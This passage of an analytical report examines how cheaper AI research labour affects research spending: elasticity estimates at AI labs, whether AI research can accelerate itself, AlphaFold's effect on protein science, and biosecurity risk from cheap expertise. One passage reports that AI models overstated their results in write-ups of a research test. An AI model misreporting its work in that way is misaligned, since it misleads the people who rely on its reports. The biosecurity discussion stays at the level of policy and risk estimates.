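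The second version accounts for the growth of AI models. A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a company with bigger models may need bigger experiments. This version therefore measures research input by the number of experiments at close to full size. If calculations become ten times cheaper but the largest model needs 100 times as many, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to pay, yet companies' spending still shifted towards them, as it would if the two were complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

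### What each estimate implies for spending

Suppose research cognition makes up a third of the cost of AI research and experimental computing makes up the rest. Suppose also that AI makes cognition ten times cheaper while the price of an experiment stays the same. With a starting budget of 100, the two estimates give very different results. The table rounds the second estimate to zero.

| ε | σ | Total spending | Of which cognition | Of which experimental computing |
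|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fall | | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 84 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 2.58 | 44 | 42 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 120 | 6 | 114 |
| 1.5 | 2.58 | 227 | 216 | 11 |

If σ is zero, the budget changes fairly little in either direction, and about 95% of it goes to experiments. If σ is 2.58, companies use cheap thinking to avoid experiments, by planning them better or learning more from small ones, so spending on experimental computing collapses even if the total budget more than doubles. Researchers whose whole job AI can do aren't protected in either case, but those whose job includes a part AI can't do are better off if σ is low.

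A rising computing bill isn't enough to show which estimate is right, because AI research labour also runs on computer chips. A company that replaced half its experiments with AI reasoning could report the same computing costs as before. Choosing between the estimates would require knowing how much computing goes to experiments and how much to AI agents.

### Why neither estimate is secure

The high estimate of σ, 2.58, is fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way, it fell to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes. With data from 2020 onwards only, it fell to 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1. Adding the size of the largest models to the equation lowered it to about zero, but if the first version were correct, this addition shouldn't have changed the estimate.

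Whitfill and Wu's estimate stayed low in all their checks, ranging from −0.77 to 0.13, but it depends heavily on one assumption. They had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year. This keeps the number of full-size experiments a company can run constant in their data, so the estimate reflects how headcount moved with pay and prices at a given model size. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

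The assumed ratio also looks doubtful. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research computing in 2024 for each dollar on final training runs, while Whitfill and Wu assume about 33 cents. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. A ratio that is wrong but constant wouldn't bias σ, because the method uses only changes over time. But the ratio may well have risen or fallen as companies' models grew.

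One objection to the production function is that it treats all researchers as interchangeable, so enough beginners can always replace an expert. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this assumption for AI research, on the grounds that no number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Many copies of a mediocre AI system might fail to replace a good researcher for the same reason.

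The function also keeps σ constant. But σ would rise if AI became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, because researchers would need fewer full-size ones. Whitfill and Wu's data, which end in 2024, can't show this because they assume that AI did no research, which is reasonable for most of that period. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

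### Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI companies differ from other research employers because their research improves the tool that does the research. If this feedback were strong enough, progress could accelerate without more people or computing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and they estimated how strong the feedback would have to be.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One unit is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. Acceleration requires

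return to research × gain in research per unit of capability × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 is how much capability rises as algorithms get more efficient, based on past models. The middle term, which is how much more productive the company's research becomes when its model is one unit better, therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

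To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher. If it makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for another recent model, each unit adds about 9% to productivity (4^(1/16) − 1). Reaching the threshold would have required research to become more than nine times as productive.

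The gap is smaller than it looks, because the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. But if the true productivity gain is only twofold, the gain per unit is about 4%, which is below the threshold under either assumption. The gain per unit is also probably growing as AI takes on more of the work, so an average since early 2025 may understate today's value.

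*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a less confident answer with a different model, in which AI must both become able to do a larger share of research tasks and do each task with less computing. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations, and the second improvement is usually the one that falls short. The model leaves out the computing that experiments need, so the chance would be lower if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

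Below the threshold, a company has to keep spending more on researchers and computing to maintain its pace of progress. Above it, progress would speed up even on a fixed budget. A company might then spend less, but it might also spend more, since each dollar would buy faster progress than before.

### A test of whether AI can invent a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether AI models can come up with the best research ideas, which is a different ability from writing most of a company's code. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its improvement, respectively, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they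 already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence that they could have invented it.

The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a company that relied on them would have needed someone to check the claims and perhaps repeat the experiments. This checking makes AI research labour more expensive than the token bill alone, and it gives companies a reason to keep experienced researchers even as AI takes over the coding.

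The test is narrow because it covers only one method, and the models that had not been exposed to that method are no longer the best available. A method good enough to serve as the target is also much harder to match than average research. Still, the result fits Anthropic's hiring. If AI can carry out most experiments but seldom finds the best idea, a company with good ideas to test has reason to hire more people who can supply them.

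### Growth that would have happened anyway

At least three causes would have raised AI companies' costs even if AI had written no code, so the increase is not necessarily a Jevons effect, although it resembles one.

Investors have given these companies enormous sums. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had most of it. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. A company with this much funding can expand its research whatever the price. But some investors are presumably paying for the prospect of automated research, so the funding isn't wholly separate from cheap cognition. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making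 such automation the core of Anthropic's business plan.

Competition pushes the same way. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this automation. When cheap AI lowers every company's research costs, a company that keeps the savings risks falling behind rivals that reinvest them. AI companies may therefore have a much higher ε than a drug company with a protected patent or a government agency without competitors. If AI companies' research spending responds strongly to price, that would be weak evidence that spending in the rest of science does too.

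Models have also been getting larger for a long time. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. People did all the research for most of that period, so today's growth in computing bills largely continues an old trend.

Some of the latest increase in spending comes from higher prices for the same chips rather than more research. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its long-term contracts. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, but much of that will be used to serve customers rather than for research.

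No similar companies do research without AI, so there is no comparison group for isolating the effect of cheap cognition. Better accounts would still help. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how many researchers they employ and what share of research spending goes to computing instead of people, both of which they consider fairly easy to measure. If the number of researchers levelled off while research spending kept rising, that would be the first clear sign that AI was replacing researchers at a company with a growing budget. The published totals could hide such a change for years, because a company can hire thousands of people in sales and support while its research staff shrinks.

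## Whether AI opens new questions or concentrates work on established ones

An AI company with more good ideas than it can test has a reason to keep spending on research. Other funders have one only if cheap cognition keeps leading to questions worth paying to answer. That is most likely when it expands the research frontier, meaning that scientists take up questions nobody had attempted before. The first paper on an unstudied protein expands the frontier, while fifty more papers on a familiar protein add to knowledge without expanding it. The expansion is smaller when the new question is closer to existing knowledge, for example when the unstudied protein closely resembles several well-known ones.

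### Research on proteins after AlphaFold

The clearest evidence comes from AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which helps determine what the protein does and which drugs can act on it. Finding one structure in the laboratory takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Scientists had found about 130,000 structures since the 1970s, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins. In July 2021 Google DeepMind published 365,000 predicted structures for free, and a year later it had published more than 200 million.

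Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated the release of AlphaFold2's predictions as a natural experiment, because the predictions added information mainly about proteins whose structures scientists didn't already know. They took 546,646 proteins from a curated database, in which only about 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. They compared how research on proteins with and without such a structure grew between 2017 and 2024, leaving out papers that simply report structures. The proteins with experimental structures started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so Hill and Stein compared percentage growth.

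Before the release of AlphaFold's predictions, research on proteins with solved and unsolved structures grew at similar rates. Afterwards, research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, and by 2024 the gap had reached 35% to 40%. Papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that the predictions caused at least part of the change. The effect shrinks to 7% to 17% if a protein counts as solved whenever scientists knew the structure of a fairly distant relative.

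In Andrea Pauli's work on how sperm and egg cells fuse, for example, a free AI prediction opened a new question and led to laboratory work that needed funding. Her laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The prediction helped her team guess that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to recognise Bouncer, and the team then ran more experiments to test the idea.

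The measured increase is relative, so it doesn't show that total research grew. Suppose biologists used to publish 100 papers a year on unsolved proteins and 100 on the others. A 20% relative rise could mean 120 papers on unsolved proteins and still 100 on the others. It could also mean about 109 and 91, which would leave the total at 200.

Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research towards proteins with newly predicted structures by 2024. They counted published tests of whether candidate drugs bind to a protein, but the estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of these tests secret. A lack of targets is an unlikely explanation, because as many as 4,500 proteins may be suitable for drugs and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein suggest that companies first need to know what a protein does in a disease, which they can't learn from its structure alone.

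### Laboratories kept solving structures

Free predictions of protein structures do not seem to have replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found that scientists deposited experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at least as fast after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021 as before, and leading journals kept publishing them. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the study period used data collected after the release, so laboratories were starting new projects as well as finishing old ones.

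Predictions also made some experiments easier. The most common way to determine a protein's structure experimentally is to record how a protein crystal scatters X-rays, and scientists usually interpret the pattern by starting from a similar structure. Before AlphaFold2, just under half of projects on proteins that had no relative with a known structure did this. The share then rose by 21 percentage points, because scientists could start from a predicted structure.

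Experiments still provide information that predictions lack. AlphaFold usually gives a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a drug attached. About 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold places with very high confidence are still meaningfully out of position. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical essay from an American professors' association (AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project), quotes Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists. Only 6% always or mostly trusted predictions enough to skip experiments, while 71% never did or usually didn't. Some experts may also keep running experiments because that is what they know how to do, even when the results add little.

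Under the earlier rule, cheaper cognition leaves the use of another input unchanged when the demand elasticity, ε, equals the elasticity of substitution, σ. Laboratory work stayed steady here, which suggests that the two were about equal but doesn't show whether they were high or low.

### Whether laboratories moved to unfamiliar proteins

The total number of protein structures can stay steady while laboratories change which proteins they study. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, measured how much of each of 530,495 proteins AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence, and compared proteins with higher and lower shares before and after its release. High-confidence prediction of a whole protein raised its experimental deposits by 41%. Follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase,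 and those that laboratories produced were more similar to proteins already solved. More structures showed familiar proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer came from new protein families.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. The share of structures from unfamiliar groups of proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold2, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicts with high confidence.

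Sun and colleagues compare the field with its own past, so they have to assume that the old decline would have continued. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with each other, so they would miss a move towards unfamiliar proteins if it affected well-predicted and badly predicted ones alike. The link with AlphaFold citations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because laboratories that had already decided to study an unfamiliar protein have the greatest need for a prediction. Hill and Stein also cite a study by Qian in which structural biologists moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold predicts best. It is not yet clear whether laboratories moved towards unfamiliar proteins or away from them.

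The evidence is more consistent for biologists who use structures in other research. Sun and colleagues estimate that by 2025 the share of these biologists' papers that deal with genes lacking an experimental structure had risen by about 22% relative to its level before AlphaFold2, after allowing for the earlier decline. Hill and Stein found a similar result, although the two studies use different databases and methods.

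### More papers on a narrower range of topics

AlphaFold is one unusually good tool, but Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied AI use of all kinds. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, they looked for it in 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

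Hao and colleagues used a language model to place papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how much of this space a batch of papers spans. AI papers spanned 4.63% less than other papers, and their range was narrower in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. AI work was concentrated where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. Papers that cited the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests many scientists were working on the same popular topic without building on each other's results.

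James Evans, a co-author of the study, told public radio that it would be "a kind of a public goods problem" if every scientist used AI on data that already exist (WKMS, 2026). Each scientist would gain, but questions with little data might go unstudied.

The 4.63% figure doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow set of papers to a broad literature can't reduce what it covers. Coverage shrinks only if scientists who take up AI abandon other topics. Papers that use the same AI methods also share vocabulary, which may make their topics look more alike than they are. Most of the data come from the years before ChatGPT, although early results for newer systems look similar.

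Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI had smaller teams. These papers averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other papers, while the drop in established scientists was much smaller. This fits the view that AI replaces beginners, and it contrasts with Fourie's finding that economists who disclose AI use credit more assistants. But the type of project could also explain the smaller teams, since analysing existing data takes fewer people than running experiments.

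Individual AI papers can be original even if they crowd into the same areas. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) studied over a million publications and defined creative papers as both novel and influential. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Those that applied existing AI tools stood out more for combining earlier work in unusual ways than for introducing new terms, which can indicate new concepts. Scientists who adapted an AI model to their own problem introduced more new terms. AI papers may score well partly because AI is fashionable and attracts citations.

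Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported more insights from other fields, but also a shift towards safer questions. Funders may encourage this caution. Ding and colleagues cite evidence from the US National Institutes of Health that proposals written with AI help are more likely to win funding, yet differ less from earlier research.

### When AI favours distant questions

Economists often model the choice between safe and distant questions by placing questions on a line. In *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021), scientists can use each known answer to estimate the answers to nearby questions, with more uncertainty at greater distances. If they know only the answer at 0, their typical error is 1 at a distance of 1, 2 at a distance of 4, and 4 at a distance of 16. Their estimates are more accurate for questions between two known answers. At 8, the typical error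 falls from about 2.8 to 2 if they also know the answer at 16.

Joshua Gans, Mohnen's co-author, treats AI as a tool for filling such gaps. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, in his two 2025 models limited or moderate AI makes work near existing knowledge easier, so scientists do more of it, and only highly capable AI leads them to more distant questions. As a rough picture, a distant discovery leaves a long gap between it and existing knowledge. AI that can fill only short gaps can do little with that discovery, but more capable AI can use it to answer many of the questions in between. If scientists then space their discoveries too far apart, growth in knowledge can slow even though AI has made research more productive.

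Sun and colleagues focus instead on where AI improves the chance of success most. In the example below, success on an unfamiliar protein is worth six times as much as success on a familiar one, and the two kinds of project cost the same.

| | Familiar protein | Unfamiliar protein |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | 10 | 60 |
| Expected value without AI | 50% × 10 = 5 | 5% × 60 = 3 |
| With AI that mostly helps on familiar proteins | 80% × 10 = 8 | 6% × 60 = 3.6 |
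| With AI that mostly helps on unfamiliar proteins | 60% × 10 = 6 | 15% × 60 = 9 |

Both tools improve both projects, but only the tool in the last row makes the unfamiliar protein the better choice. Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold2 is that kind of tool, because it predicts a protein's structure well even when scientists haven't solved the structure of any close relative. A tool that helps mainly where earlier papers are plentiful would have the opposite effect.

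### How competition can make research more cautious

Firms also have to consider their rivals. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a firm chooses how different the ideas it combines should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge. The winner earns a monopoly profit until somebody replaces its product, so the value of an innovation is

annual profit / (interest rate + yearly rate of replacement).

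An innovation that earns $10 million a year in profit is worth about $67 million at a 5% interest rate if rivals replace it after ten years on average, but only about $18 million if they replace it after two. AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps rivals replace the resulting innovations sooner.

In the model, as firms automate more research tasks, they may choose more distant ideas at first and then turn back to safer, nearby ones. They turn back because the model assumes that a distant combination opens more opportunities for other firms, which use them to replace the innovator sooner. Without that assumption, more automation would never push firms towards nearby ideas, because faster replacement alone reduces the value of every innovation.

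Growth in knowledge depends on how often innovations arrive and how much each one adds. If one arrives every five years on average and adds 50%, knowledge grows by about 8% a year. If automation makes innovations 50% more frequent but each adds only 20%, growth falls to about 5.5%. If innovations instead become three times as frequent, growth rises to about 11%, even though each still adds only 20%.

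Gans's models have the opposite order, with cautious research first and distant research later. His result depends on what AI can do, while the one in *Bridging Distant Ideas* depends on how firms respond to competitors, so both effects could occur at once. *Bridging Distant Ideas* illustrates the slowdown with a simulation, which shows that it is possible but not how likely it is. The competitive argument also applies mainly to companies, because an academic usually gains recognition when others build on her discovery.

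### Mathematics, where thinking is nearly the whole cost

Mathematics, which Hao and colleagues left out of their study, best shows what AI does when experiments don't slow it down. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. That was in May 2026. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

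On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof that a computer could check was ready the next day. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

All three were established questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades, so answering them did not in itself open new ones. AI companies have an obvious reason to choose famous problems, and these successes are weak evidence of how mathematicians ordinarily use AI. The answers can still lead to new work. The Jacobian counterexample doesn't cover two dimensions, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture leaves mathematicians to find out how many pairs are possible. The local smoothing proof, in contrast, also settled two other central conjectures, leaving fewer large problems to work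 on.

The supply of new questions matters more for spending in mathematics than in laboratory science. In the earlier example of a field where cognition is 90% of the cost and σ is 0.5, free cognition makes research 99% cheaper. Total spending would then fall to a tenth of its old level if ε were 0.5, and rise tenfold if ε were 1.5. If AI works through the known problems faster than anyone poses new ones worth paying for, the fall in spending is more plausible.

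### What new questions do to demand

Suppose funders have a list of 1,000 projects worth paying for, and 100 are completed each year. If each finished project suggests on average half a new one of the same quality, the list shrinks by 50 a year and runs out in 20 years. Doubling the pace with AI would use it up in ten. But if each project suggests 1.2 new ones, the list grows by 20 a year at the old pace and by 40 a year at the doubled pace. Faster research adds to demand when it opens enough new questions, and depletes it when scientists mostly repeat familiar work.

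Some follow-up work does more than repeat earlier results. For example, a new structure of a familiar protein with a drug attached may start a drug project. But Mohnen and Gans point out that structures from remote protein families also help train later AI systems, and the laboratory that produces one doesn't receive that benefit. Laboratories may therefore produce too few of the structures that would make later discoveries possible.

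AlphaFold gives a rough idea of how much demand a successful tool can add. In the earlier calculation, business spending would hold steady after AI cut the cost of research only if firms wanted about 55% to 70% more research at any given price. By 2024, research on newly predicted proteins had risen by 35% to 40% relative to research on other proteins, and some of that increase may have replaced other research. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AlphaFold made only one input cheaper and Hill and Stein counted papers, not money. Still, an increase of that size in one part of biology is weak evidence that new questions will keep total spending up.

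The effect on total spending also depends on who would pay for the new projects. The clearest growth was in basic biology, where a public agency with a fixed budget can fund a study of a newly predicted protein only by turning down something else. Drug companies could increase their budgets, but Hill and Stein found no sign by 2024 that early drug research had moved towards these proteins. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project reports a 5% to 10% rise since 2025 in medical patents that refer to these proteins, which may mean companies are becoming interested.

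## Gain-of-function work and other dangerous research

The danger from research depends on how much risky work people do and who does it, so it can rise while total spending on science falls. In the earlier example, where the price of research halved and the demand elasticity, ε, was 0.5, firms did 41% more research for 29% less money. If the share of risky projects stayed the same, firms would also do 41% more of them.

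An increase in the number of groups doing dangerous research can matter more than an increase in the number of projects. Suppose ten groups each spend $5 million on one line of this work, for a total of $50 million. If the cost falls to $400,000 per group and a hundred groups do the work, total spending falls to $40 million, but an accident or a bad decision can happen in ten times as many places.

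Cheap research cognition could increase the danger from gain-of-function work and other hazardous research in two ways, by expanding research of every kind and by letting more people attempt risky work. Physical needs such as laboratories and materials limit both effects, and cheaper research on vaccines and other defences could reduce the harm.

### The argument over gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as altering bacteria to produce insulin. The disputed research could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, scientists do this work to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures before an outbreak. For example, if scientists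 know which changes would help an animal virus spread among people, health agencies can watch for those changes in the wild.

Critics reply that an accident could start the outbreak the research was meant to prevent, and that published results could help someone cause one deliberately. The COVID-19 pandemic made the argument much more heated. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals.

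The case against the riskiest projects holds however that pandemic began. A project with a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill 10 million people kills 1,000 people on average, and its benefits have to be large enough to justify that. Almost all of this harm would fall on people outside the laboratory, so the laboratory can accept a dangerous project for much the same reason that firms turn down useful ones when most of the benefit goes to others.

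### More research of every kind

The 41% figure may overstate the growth in danger, because most of the danger comes from experiments. In the worked example where ε and σ are both 0.5, the amount of research grew by about 70%, but spending on experiments and equipment didn't change.

AI could make some research safer if scientists can answer a question with a simulation instead of an experiment on a live pathogen. But better planning also makes experiments more likely to succeed, including those that would produce something dangerous. A design or a set of instructions can also be dangerous before anyone enters a laboratory, because it can help other people do harm.

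### More people able to attempt risky work

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several groups can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides for itself whether doing so is wise. Even if they all mean well, some will underestimate the risk. The most optimistic group then decides for everyone, because only one group has to act.

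If each group has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n groups does so is

1 − 0.99^n.

The last column of the table shows what happens if each group also needs approval from a separate reviewer, who independently makes the same mistake 1% of the time.

| Number of groups | Chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead | The same, with an independent reviewer |
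|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | about 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that groups in this position give more weight to what the others think, and hold back if most of the others would. That is hard to arrange when the groups compete or don't know that the others exist.

In practice, mistakes aren't fully independent. If every group asks the same AI model whether its project is safe, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where the groups always err together, the chance that any of them wrongly goes ahead stays at 1% however many there are, but if one does, all hundred do. Newcomers may also make mistakes more often than established laboratories. If a hundred groups each had an independent 3% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one wrong decision would be 95%.

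The curse concerns people with good intentions, but cheap expertise may also help people who want to cause harm, if AI can replace the training they lack.

### Trials with novices

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks, most of which modelled the steps needed to make a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

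Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

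The result surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, had collected predictions from 77 people. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists predicted 40% and superforecasters 16%.

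Novices do much better with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people, 10 of them without a scientific background, on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The usual explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from text.

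Part of the gap arose simply because the AI models gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial. On one task, nearly half of the participants who had seemed ready for the practical work had already gone wrong in planning. Of those with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, about twice the rate the original figures implied. They may also have been the more capable participants, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have raised everyone to that level. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

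In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) similarly warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. They work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the reanalysis, so their paper and the reanalysis aren't fully independent.

The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may need AI only to move into a neighbouring field. They matter more than novices for the unilateralist's curse because they could soon increase the number of groups able to attempt risky work.

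Even a large effect on novices might change the overall risk less than it seems. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the trial's results, those who answered again lowered their median to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they raised it to 0.7%. They evidently think that an outbreak depends on much more than a novice's success in a laboratory.

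### Physical limits

A dangerous experiment needs a suitable laboratory, materials, trained staff and containment (the equipment and procedures that keep a pathogen inside the building). AI makes none of these much cheaper, so the cost of the riskiest work is unlikely to fall from $5 million to $400,000, as it did in the opening example. If $3 million of the $5 million pays for physical work that planning can't reduce, the project still costs $3 million when cognition is free, and few new groups can afford it. Automated laboratories could lower that figure, but so far they handle a limited range of experiments.

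Containment is also a cost that a careless group can avoid. A hypothetical project might cost $1 million, with $600,000 for cognition, $300,000 for experiments and $100,000 for containment. Skipping containment would save 10%. If AI cut the cost of cognition to $60,000, the project would cost $460,000, and skipping containment would save 22%. A new group may be more tempted to skip it, because it may lack an established laboratory's inspectors and reputation.

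Private money can also buy physical capacity. Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). Nothing suggests that the laboratory does dangerous work, but its opening shows that a well-funded company with no history in biology can enter the field quickly.

### Cheaper defensive research

AI can also help scientists find vaccines and treatments and detect outbreaks sooner. Defenders have some advantages over anyone planning an attack, including larger budgets, legal access to laboratories and the freedom to work together. However, a vaccine also needs clinical trials, factories and distribution, and cheap cognition helps much less with those steps.

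Companies have little reason to prepare for outbreaks that may never happen. Suppose a vaccine would earn $2 billion if a certain outbreak occurred, and the chance of that is 2%. Its expected revenue is $40 million. If AI cuts the cost of developing it from $200 million to $100 million, a company still won't develop it. A government that thinks the outbreak would cause $50 billion of avoidable damage should be willing to pay up to $1 billion for the vaccine, even before AI lowers the cost.

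Defensive research depends on public budgets, which change little with the price of research. If a legislature treats cheap AI as a reason to spend less on science, defensive research could shrink while private groups find risky work easier to afford. Fear may influence these budgets more than price does. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the American government is reviving biosecurity work, years after deep cuts, because it fears biological attacks that use AI.

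### Whether faster science is worth the risk

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the benefits of science against this danger. He assumes that biology will at some point let small groups engineer much deadlier viruses, which begins a "time of perils" with a higher annual risk of death. He asks whether the world would be better off pausing science for one year, which would delay both the danger and the benefits.

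Clancy explains the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science brings the danger forward by a year, so the child faces one more year of it. If d is the added yearly risk of death, the parent has a chance d of losing the child, and with it the grandchild who would never be born, which makes the cost 2d lifetimes. The benefits take decades to spread, so only the grandchild receives them. Clancy estimates that a year of science improves a lifetime by 0.125% through higher income and by 0.261% through better health. The two sides are equal when

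2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, or d ≈ 0.19%.

His preferred model, which covers the whole population and puts less weight on a future that is hard to predict, has a lower break-even point of 0.12% a year. For comparison, COVID-19 raised the average person's risk of death by about 0.1% in 2021.

Clancy estimates the danger using a forecasting tournament in which up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts debated each other. He calculated the yearly risks that would fit their answers.

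| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Roughly equivalent to the COVID-19 deaths of 2021 | every 48 years | every 2.5 years |
| How many times higher the risk would have to be to reach 0.12% | 57 | 3 |
| Added risk of human extinction per year | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

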